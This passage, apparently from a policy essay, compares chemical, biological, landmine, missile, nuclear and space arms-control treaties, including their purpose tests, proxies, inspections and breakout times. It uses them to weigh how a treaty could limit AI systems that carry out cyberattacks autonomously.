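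Restraint failed where the victim could not retaliate with gas. Italy used gas against Ethiopian forces in 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas in China when it was bound by the Hague ban of 1899 but not by the Protocol, which it had signed in 1925 and did not ratify until 1970. If fear of retaliation explains the restraint elsewhere, the lawful stockpiles helped to enforce the ban on use.

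Chemical weapons kept for retaliation look the same to an enemy as those kept for a first strike. The Allies worried that Germany might discover their gas, assume they planned to use it and attack first. When a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from a damaged ship in December 1943, the Allies tried hard to keep the release secret.

The Protocol failed most plainly in the 1980s, when Iraq began using gas against Iranian troops even though both countries had been parties for half a century. *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War* (1984), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reported that a UN team had conclusively verified one of the attacks Iran alleged. UN specialists returned to the battlefield in later years, and in 1986 they found Iraq using gas more intensively than before.

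The evidence led to very little action. In May 1988 the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons and said it expected "both sides" to refrain, according to *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council* (1988). It also asked states to control exports of chemicals to the two countries. In July the Iraqi foreign minister told a press conference in Bonn that his government was using the weapons. Nobody reacted, according to *Silent World Fuels Growth of Chemical Arsenals*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from that summer. A later resolution condemned use "in defiance of" the May resolution, according to the text reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Council never imposed sanctions on Iraq for the gas attacks.

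In the Iran-Iraq war, investigators established that Iraq had used chemical weapons, and Iraq admitted it. Powerful states did not punish Iraq because they preferred it to Iran. Critics of conduct rules often cite the difficulty of identifying attackers, but the obstacle in this case was unwillingness to punish a known one. A possession ban also depends on states' willingness to punish violations, though a violation may be discovered before anyone has died from it.

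### How the 1993 convention defines a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Each member state agrees "never under any circumstances" to do these things, which rules out using chemical weapons even in retaliation. Members must also destroy their existing weapons and the plants that made them.

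Its drafters still had the problem that defeated the export ban in 1925, since a country can't close its chemical industry. They solved it with the general-purpose criterion, which defines a banned item by the purpose for which somebody holds it. Zanders traces the idea to technical committees that took up the unanswered questions from 1925. Article II of the convention, as the OPCW publishes it, applies the criterion in stages. (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty.)

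Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is "intended for purposes not prohibited" and its "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine is a toxic chemical because it can kill or injure through its chemical action on the body. A city waterworks could still hold forty tonnes of it, since purifying water is a permitted purpose and that quantity may suit a large waterworks. An army laboratory that claimed to be testing gas masks with forty tonnes of sarin, a nerve agent, would fail the quantity requirement, since it needs only a small amount.

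Chlorine becomes a weapon when an air force acquires it to drop on a town, even before anyone loads it into a cylinder. Shells, bombs and other devices "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals are also weapons, even when empty.

Inspectors can apply this by judging purpose from physical evidence, such as how much of the chemical there is, how pure it is and whether there are shells nearby. The criterion also covers poisons that no one has invented yet, because it doesn't rely on a list.

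The convention does contain lists of chemicals, known as schedules, but only to identify those that governments and inspectors should watch most closely.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very little, mainly research, medicine and testing protective gear | A state may hold no more than one tonne in total |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes, in moderate amounts | Plants above set thresholds declare their activity and receive inspectors |
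| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics, in very large amounts | Plants declare output above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those above 200 |

Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. A government that gasses people with chlorine still violates the convention, but inspectors have no routine reason to visit the factory that made it.

### Declarations, inspections and what Syria hid

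A new member must declare any chemical weapons and production plants it has to the OPCW within 30 days, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide by India's national authority for the treaty. Inspectors then check the weapons against the declaration and watch the state destroy them. They also routinely visit civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals to check that nobody is diverting the chemicals.

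For suspicions about anything else, the convention provides challenge inspections, in which any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host can cover unrelated equipment or documents but can't refuse the inspection, and the organisation's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection powers in any arms treaty, but no member used it in the convention's first quarter-century. A request would have publicly accused another member, and if inspectors had found nothing, the accuser would have been embarrassed and the other member cleared.

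The convention has led its members to destroy their chemical weapons, which no ban on use could do. The OPCW (2023) announced that the United States had destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. Members had by then destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under inspection. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The American work ran late, and the deadline moved several times (Nayan, 2023, *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

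These totals cover only what governments declared. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Geneva Protocol had bound Syria for decades, but Zanders reads it as a contract between states that did not protect a government's domestic opponents. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction, but it kept some weapons. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and they also attributed several chlorine attacks to it.

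UN News' *Syria* reports that from 2014 the OPCW repeatedly said it could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. Proof that the declaration was incomplete came only after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), the OPCW's director-general told members in a speech that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Early in November her staff located what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Russia's delegate at the Security Council questioned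 how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

So inspections did not stop the Syrian government, a determined violator, and they did not find what it had hidden while it still controlled the territory. They did establish that its account of its weapons was inconsistent, years before anyone could open the stores. The Geneva Protocol would not have required Syria to give any account.

### A possession ban without inspectors

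The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came two decades later. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and uses a similar purpose test, but it has no inspectorate and no routine way to check declarations. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or complain to the Security Council, where the largest powers hold vetoes.

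The Soviet Union helped to draft this treaty and then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in institutes disguised as civilian pharmaceutical research centres. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not demand access to it, and the programme went on until after the Soviet collapse. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

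The United States, by contrast, had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because its leaders saw little use for them when they already had nuclear weapons. The treaty locked in that decision. The same treaty therefore coincided with full disarmament in one superpower and secret expansion in the other, so it is hard to attribute either result to the ban on possession.

### Landmines, and five countries that left

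Rules on landmines went through the same sequence much faster. A 1980 protocol to the convention on conventional weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place, barred armies from aiming mines at civilians and required them to record where they laid planned minefields. A stricter version in 1996 extended the rules to civil wars, required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and required those outside fenced and guarded areas to self-destruct after a time. Armies could still stock and lay as many mines as they wanted.

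Campaigners and a group of mostly middle-sized states thought this far too weak and negotiated their own treaty outside the consensus forum. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the production, use, storage and transfer of victim-activated anti-personnel mines. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as Delval and Rogers (2025) point out in *Legality and Reality*, or charges that a soldier sets off by command. The ban therefore depends on whether a soldier or the victim triggers the explosion, which makes it one of the few bans on possession that already depend on human direction. It also has the problem described for attack agents with an approval step, because some directional mines can be set off by either a soldier's trigger or a tripwire.

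The treaty worked well for two decades. Members destroyed more than 55 million mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but rose again as wars spread in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine and armed groups made their own mines. The treaty also influenced some states that never joined. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), until 2024 the United States had made no new mines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had sent none abroad. It then supplied some to Ukraine. Russia, which also never joined, has used them widely there.

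Russia's invasion of Ukraine made landmines more useful to Russia's neighbours, and five of them left the Ottawa treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026), and Poland on 20 February, according to Sandboxx (2026). Ukraine tried to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and a state at war can't withdraw from it either. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth lifted the limits on where American forces may lay mines.

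All five left lawfully, with six months' notice. But Poland had dismantled its whole stockpile by 2016, and Abramson reports that it, Finland and Lithuania planned to resume production. A country leaving the 1996 rules on use could have changed its tactics the next day, whereas one leaving a possession ban has to build or buy the weapon first, and its neighbours can watch it do so. Nuclear negotiators call the equivalent delay breakout time and try to lengthen it.

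### Why gas disarmament worked better than the promise not to use gas

People who favour capability limits for AI often cite chemical weapons. The 1925 ban on use left huge arsenals in place and did not prevent chemical attacks in Ethiopia and Iran, while the 1993 ban on possession led to the destruction of every declared stockpile. The comparison is fair but limited, because several other things also changed between the two treaties.

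Gas lost much of its military value because it drifts back over the troops who release it and well-equipped armies learned to protect themselves. The end of the Cold War also let Washington and Moscow, the two largest holders, settle their differences over chemical arsenals before the convention was complete. They were ready to disarm, and the convention gave them a way to do so and to check on each other. Iraq and Syria valued gas more because their victims had poor protection and no gas of their own. Both used it, even though Iraq was bound by a ban on use and Syria, from 2013, by a ban on possession.

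The mine treaty follows the same pattern. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and the United States cited the defence of South Korea. Five members that border Russia left when mines seemed necessary to them, although Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Possession bans appear to hold best among states that can do without the weapon. That is discouraging for a ban on autonomous cyberattack capabilities, which the strongest states value highly.

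Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions helps show how much inspection added. Both conventions banned possession and defined what was banned by its purpose, but only the chemical one gave outsiders a regular way to question a government's account. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted about twenty years without a formal finding against it, whereas the OPCW questioned Syria's chemical weapons declaration almost from the start. This contrast is limited evidence, because Syria was a weak state under intense foreign pressure and the Soviet Union was a superpower.

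The effect of the older taboo is harder to measure. Overy doubts that law restrained anyone in 1940 who had a strong reason to act. But the military delegates in 1925 had good reason to insist that limits on supply would mean little without a shared view that use was wrong. The later treaty depended on that view, because a ban on holding chemicals for a "prohibited purpose" works only if the parties have already agreed which purposes those are.

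### A purpose test for attack software

A drafter could add the same test to the ability clause:

> No party shall develop or possess an AI system able to carry out a cyberattack without human direction, unless it holds the system for a permitted purpose, in a form and on a scale that suit that purpose.

The exception would fix the clause's worst fault by letting security teams and other defenders keep the systems they need. A general-purpose coding model would be lawful even though it can break into computer systems, much as chlorine is lawful. The test would also cover new kinds of system without anyone having to update a list, whereas rules that define hacking tools by their technical features tend to cover new systems poorly.

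It would work reasonably well on the cyber equivalent of shells. Suppose investigators found an agent set up with stolen passwords for a foreign power company, a map of its control network and rented servers to route the traffic through. That collection has no defensive explanation, and a court could treat it as a weapon even if no one had started the agent.

The final stage of the chemical test, which looks at type and quantity, is harder to apply to the model itself. The quantity of sarin indicates its purpose, because a laboratory needs grams and an army needs tonnes. But one copy of a model serves a security firm and an attacker equally well, and either can make a thousand more for almost nothing. Type doesn't separate them either, because a defender learns too little from practising against a weakened attacker. A regulator would need substitutes for quantity, and might ask how many unreported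 software flaws the holder is storing, or how much computing power it has reserved for attack runs and against whose networks. A state could explain away most of the answers as preparation for defence.

An AI agent's purpose can also change without leaving anything for an inspector to find. Diverting chlorine from a waterworks requires lorries, cylinders and people willing to fill them, whereas redirecting an agent from its owner's network to someone else's may require only a new line in its instructions.

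The drafters of the chemical weapons ban already had an agreement from 1925 on which purposes to prohibit. States have no comparable agreement about cyberattacks, and most states capable of them break into foreign networks to gather intelligence. In *Look Toward Norms, Not Treaties, to Regulate Digital Weapons*, Król argues that arms control needs weapons that rivals can see and count, and that digital weapons can be neither seen nor counted. He proposes starting with a taboo, modelled on the one against gas, on cyberattacks that cause physical damage and civilian casualties, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids.

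Król's main example is weaker than he suggests. He cites the American response to the 2017 Syrian gas attack as evidence that states enforce the chemical taboo by force, but investigators later found that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Still, a taboo on attacking hospitals would at least give a purpose test something to prohibit. Without such a taboo, a government could hold an autonomous attack system for espionage or "active defence" and truthfully declare that its purpose was permitted.

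## Missile and nuclear treaties: how negotiators made capability visible

Inspectors can often infer a chemical's purpose from how much of it they find, but Cold War missile negotiators had to limit capabilities that aren't visible from outside, such as a missile's range or a radar's usefulness in battle. They used proxies, which were features that the other side could observe and that the parties agreed to treat as the capability itself.

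### Missile defences and tests "in an ABM mode"

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Each feared that the other, once defended, might attack without risking retaliation, and each would have responded to the other's defences by building more missiles. The treaty let each country defend two small areas, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each.

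Both countries also had many anti-aircraft missiles, which might be able to hit incoming warheads if improved. Article VI of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) therefore forbids the parties to give other missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them "in an ABM mode".

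The treaty's wording on capabilities works like the ability clause, and it was almost impossible to check. Neither country had a right to send inspectors. Each relied on its own satellites and radars, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. A Soviet analyst could not tell from a satellite photograph whether an American anti-aircraft missile could stop a warhead. But the analyst could watch a test, in which a target flies like a warhead, a radar tracks it and an interceptor takes off.

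The parties to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not define "in an ABM mode" when they signed it. The United States later issued its own definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. It would count a test as being in an ABM mode if the target flew like a strategic missile, if the flight was made in conjunction with an ABM test at the same test range, or if the flight went higher than any aircraft target required.

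The two governments agreed on a shared definition in November 1978, through a commission that the treaty had set up for questions of compliance. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*, equipment counts as tested in an ABM mode in these cases:

- an interceptor missile, if an ABM radar has guided it against a strategic missile or a target that flies like one, or has guided it after launch from an ABM launcher
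- a launcher, if someone has used it to launch an ABM interceptor
- a radar, if it has tracked such a target and guided an interceptor towards it, or has done part of this work alongside an ABM radar

A test counts whether or not the interceptor hits anything, so the parties never had to agree on how good the equipment was. To reduce false alarms, they exempted early-warning radars and radars that track objects in space, since both follow missiles in normal operation. They also agreed not to test air defences and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) equipment at the same time on the same range, so that neither party would mistake one kind of test for the other.

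In the 1990s, the United States and Russia disagreed over the definition of an ABM system. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, some of which might also have had a limited ability to stop strategic ones. American negotiators proposed that a system should count as an ABM system only if it had demonstrated that ability against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russian negotiators replied that a system could have the ability without demonstrating it. They wanted a limit of 3 kilometres per second on the interceptor's own speed, whatever its owner tested it against.

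The 1997 compromise exempted slower interceptors, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Tests of faster interceptors had to stay within the same target limits, but each country would judge for itself whether those interceptors complied with the treaty. The Russian objection applies to any proxy based on tests, because a party can stay just below the limit in public and still acquire much of the ability. The dispute lost its importance when the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty to build a national missile defence.

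### A radar in the wrong place

Article VI also required the parties to put new early-warning radars on the edge of the country, facing outward. A radar deep inland could follow warheads as they came down and direct interceptors towards them. These large radars take years to build, so limiting their location gave each side a long warning if the other started preparing a national defence.

In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar stood about 750 kilometres from the Mongolian border, the nearest one, and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

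Photographs showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, though they couldn't prove its purpose. In a December 1986 note, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna's orientation contradicted Article VI. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the American government said that halting construction wasn't enough and made dismantling the radar a condition of any new agreement on strategic arms. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Workers began dismantling it the following May.

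The radar was probably not part of a forbidden defence. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, relies on two former Soviet negotiators, who say it was an early-warning radar that the military put inland to save money, because building at a permitted site in the far north would have been extremely difficult. On their account, the use of location as a proxy made a radar with a lawful purpose a violation. That is a drawback of proxies, but a rule about purpose would have left the two governments arguing, perhaps indefinitely, over the Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking.

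### A range band for missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and barred both parties from possessing, producing or flight-testing any ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Such missiles in Europe could reach their targets within minutes. The treaty still allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

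A limit on range means little until the parties agree how to measure it. The treaty text at the Reagan Library (1987) measures the range of new missiles differently for each type. A ballistic missile, which coasts in an arc after its engine burns out, has the greatest range "to which it has been tested". A cruise missile flies under power like an aircraft, and its range is the greatest distance it could cover in its "standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". The other side can watch the tests that determine a ballistic missile's range, but it has to estimate the design that determines a cruise missile's range.

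The drafters also wrote rules that covered whole types of missile and launcher. Once a party had flight-tested or deployed one missile of a type to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. If one had a forbidden range, all were treated as having it. If a launcher had ever held or fired a banned type, all launchers of its kind counted as launchers for that type. A party couldn't exempt a particular missile by arguing that it had a smaller fuel tank, and inspectors didn't have to examine each one.

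The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the end of May 1991. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. Inspectors watched the work, and the procedures were meant to make the destruction irreversible. For example, workers had to cut the chassis of a Pershing II launcher into two roughly equal pieces at a point that was not an assembly joint, so that nobody could bolt it back together.

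To check that no missiles existed beyond those declared, inspectors first visited the declared sites, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, and compared what they found with the lists. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a limit that later fell to 10. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one factory in the other country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still assembled a lawful long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned missile.

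For up to three years, either side could also ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles so that satellites could see the missiles. The host had six hours to comply and then had to leave the missiles in view until twelve hours after the request.

The United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540. The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date.

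### The 9M729

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in a 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, that Russia had probably begun developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s, after the treaty's inspections had ended. Even those inspections might have missed it, because they covered declared sites and the resident inspectors watched ballistic missile factories.

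According to Coats, Russia used an exception in the treaty. The parties were still allowed to develop missiles for ships and aircraft, so they could test a cruise missile at long range from a fixed launcher if they did not intend to base it on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

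Russian officials acknowledged the missile only after the United States had published its designation. They then said its range was 480 kilometres and that they had never tested it beyond the limit. The testing record could have been a good defence for a ballistic missile, but for a cruise missile the treaty counted how far it was able to fly. The United States therefore had to prove that the design could exceed the limit, mostly from intelligence it would not publish.

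Russia made a similar accusation in return about American missile-defence sites in Europe, which use a version of the launcher that US warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The War Zone reported that the United States insisted the land version could not fire them. Both governments were again arguing about what a piece of equipment could do, which the proxies were supposed to prevent.

The treaty banned missiles and launchers by type, which made a settlement harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the American finding meant that every missile of the 9M729's type and every launcher of the type that had fired it violated the treaty. The launcher apparently belonged to the Iskander system, which Russia also uses for lawful short-range missiles. If so, admitting the violation could have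 required Russia to give up much more than the 9M729 missiles.

The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended. Better drafting would not have removed some causes of its failure. Krepon suspects that the Russian general staff wanted back what Mikhail Gorbachev had conceded in 1987. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles.

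Russia said for six years that it would not be the first to deploy such missiles in any region, then dropped that promise in August 2025. Later that month it began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian official cited by The Moscow Times (2025). One launched on 5 October reportedly flew more than 1,200 kilometres, and analysts reviewed images of debris with the missile's designation on it. A flight that long makes the claimed range of 480 kilometres hard to believe, though a flight in 2025 doesn't strictly prove what the missile could do in 2015.

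### The right to enrich uranium

The missile treaties left little latent capability, since the parties could destroy the banned weapons without losing anything civilians needed. Nuclear negotiators didn't have that option, because the machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. Fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enrich uranium by raising this proportion.

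The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, bans all members except the five it recognises as nuclear-armed from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. It leaves the underlying technology lawful, and Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of their nuclear material and checks that none has gone missing.

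The IAEA sets its goals for these inspections according to how close the material is to use in a bomb. It estimates that a state could make one weapon from highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It tries to detect the loss of that amount within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take longer to turn into a weapon.

Under these rules a government can lawfully come very close to having a bomb. Japan enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, and complies with the treaty. A member can withdraw with only three months' notice. North Korea made plutonium while a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until the 1991 Gulf War, after which the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared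 activity.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. Alliances deserve some of the credit, since several states that could have built a bomb relied on American protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave these states a way to keep their nuclear industries and show their neighbours that they were not arming.

### Limiting latent capability in Iran

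In 2002 an opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment plant in Iran, and other governments doubted that the country's nuclear programme was peaceful. By 2015 American officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a period known as breakout time. That year Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators aimed to extend breakout time to at least a year and hold it there for at least ten years, so that other governments could respond after inspectors raised the alarm.

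Iran accepted three main caps in return for sanctions relief. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges use) at that level, and enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It had previously installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

The enrichment level matters because most of the work of making bomb material is over by the time the uranium is good enough for a power station. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, a plant has to remove roughly 809 of the others, which leaves 7 in 191. To reach 20 percent, it removes another 156, which leaves 7 in 35. To reach 90 percent, it removes only 27 more.

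Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The table applies the standard formula to 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures are based on about 0.9 units a year for each old centrifuge and leave out the time needed to reconnect the machines. The waste in each row is assumed to have about the same percentage of uranium-235 as the starting material in the row above, or 0.3 percent in the first row.

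| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time on 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7 percent | 6,100 kg | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| 3.67 percent | 840 kg | 1,500 units | 4 months |
| 20 percent | 150 kg | 290 units | 3 weeks |
| 60 percent | 50 kg | 60 units | 5 days |

The cap on centrifuges makes all the times in the last column longer. With 19,000 centrifuges of the same type, Iran could have enriched natural uranium into enough material for a bomb in under four months.

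The stockpile cap kept Iran from starting at the second row of the table. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, roughly a quarter of the 840 kilograms needed for one bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, and producing enough for a bomb would have taken just under a year, close to the negotiators' target. Before the agreement, Iran held about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched gas, enough for several bombs.

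Without the cap on enrichment level, the cap on stock would have achieved little. At 20 percent enrichment, the same 203 kilograms of uranium would have been more than enough for one bomb, and the permitted centrifuges could have enriched the amount needed to weapons grade in about three weeks.

These estimates assume Iran would use the sites inspectors knew about. To make a secret plant harder to build, the agreement also let the IAEA monitor Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Iran removed the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. It also promised not to do certain weapon design work, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions, but inspectors would have struggled to check this. Breakout time doesn't include building the bomb itself, which would probably have taken months longer.

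Critics objected mainly that the caps would expire. The limit on centrifuges lasted ten years, and the limits on the enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level lasted fifteen. President Barack Obama conceded that by then breakout time could shrink almost to zero, even if Iran complied fully. Supporters answered that a verified breakout time of one year was better than the existing two or three months, and that the inspections would last longer than the caps.

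The agreement did not last long enough to test that argument. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the caps one after another. It began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, and by 2023 American officials estimated breakout time at about twelve days.

When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. The United States bombed three of the sites that month. Iran then restricted inspections, and the IAEA could no longer say where all the material was. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September. In October Iran declared it was no longer bound by the agreement's limits, and by the start of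 2026 nobody was applying them.

The caps on Iran's nuclear program worked as designed while the parties observed them. The first large breach came from the United States, whose own uranium was not capped. Iran kept its centrifuges and expertise, so it could exceed the caps fairly quickly once it chose to. The year of warning was useful only if other governments wanted to use it to save the agreement.

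### Tests, types and stocks in AI

The UK AI Security Institute's trial of Mythos Preview on a practice network is an AI counterpart to a missile test. Drafters could copy the 1978 definition and count any such trial, successful or not, as a test "in an attack mode". But satellites can't detect a trial inside a data centre as they can a missile test. Like the ability clause, this rule would also apply to defenders.

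Applying the INF method for ballistic missiles to AI models could do real harm. The rule would define a model's ability as the most that anyone had seen it do, so a company could keep its model lawful by never testing it. Military planners are reluctant to rely on an untested missile, but an untested model may still work very well. The rule would therefore reward companies for not finding out what the most dangerous systems can do.

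The method for cruise missiles is closer to what an AI agreement would need. A model's "standard design mode" might be a fixed set of tools, a number of attempts and a budget of time and money. The parties would then have to agree on how to draw out the most that a model can do, which is called elicitation. A developer would want its model tested with weak tools, while a rival would want strong ones. As with the 9M729, the accused party would hold most of the evidence.

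The rule about types carries over better in one respect, because copies of a model with the same parameters are more alike than any two missiles. A successful attack by one copy is therefore good evidence about what all of them can do. It is harder to decide when a changed model becomes a new type. Further training or better tools can add skills in days, and the owner can argue that the altered model should be judged afresh. Drafters could treat every model derived from a banned one as banned unless its developer showed otherwise, but that would cover many harmless products.

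The cap on material has no good counterpart for the model itself, because a model is very easy to copy. The computing power that runs the copies is a closer match because it is physical and scarce, but capping it would mainly limit how many attacks a party could run at once.

Breakout time therefore also works differently for AI. Training is slow and expensive, like the first stage of enrichment, but it is over once the model exists. A capable model behind a filter resembles uranium enriched to 60 percent, since its owner may need only hours or days to remove the filter. For a year's warning, a treaty would have to require parties to delete such models, so that a violator had to train a new one. Inspectors would then have to verify that nobody had kept a copy, which they could not do by weighing what was left, as the IAEA can with uranium.

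## Space weapons: a ban on objects against limits on behaviour

Governments have argued for more than forty years about whether to ban weapons in space or harmful acts there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites, which armies use for navigation, communication and warning of attack.

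In 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions on space weapons. According to West and Azcárate Ortega's *Norms for Outer Space* (2022), the Soviet bloc's resolution sought a treaty against stationing any weapon in space, while the Western states' resolution sought a ban on anti-satellite systems. Both sought to ban hardware, but each focused on the hardware its sponsors feared most. The Western states later moved to rules on behaviour, while Russia and China continued to seek a ban on weapons in orbit.

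### The Russian and Chinese draft

In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states that decides by consensus. Parties to the treaty would promise not to place weapons in orbit or on other celestial bodies, and not to threaten or use force against objects in space.

A party would break the first promise only when it launched a weapon. An American analysis circulated by the United Nations pointed out that a state could still develop, produce and store orbital weapons on Earth. Russia and China revised the draft in June 2014 without closing this gap. The American delegate, Robert Wood, warned that a state could build up "a readily deployable space-based weapons break-out capability", according to SpaceNews.

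The 1967 treaty has the same weakness. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. The treaty bans only placing such weapons in space, so developing one would not have broken it. Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit.

The Russian and Chinese draft's definition of a weapon in outer space also leaves out missiles fired from the ground. It covers only a kind of "outer space object", meaning a device that is both placed in space and designed to operate there, and a missile that flies up to hit a satellite only passes through. The promise not to use force would cover an attack with such a missile on another country's satellite. But the draft defines force as action against objects that other states control, so a state could practise by destroying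 its own satellite.

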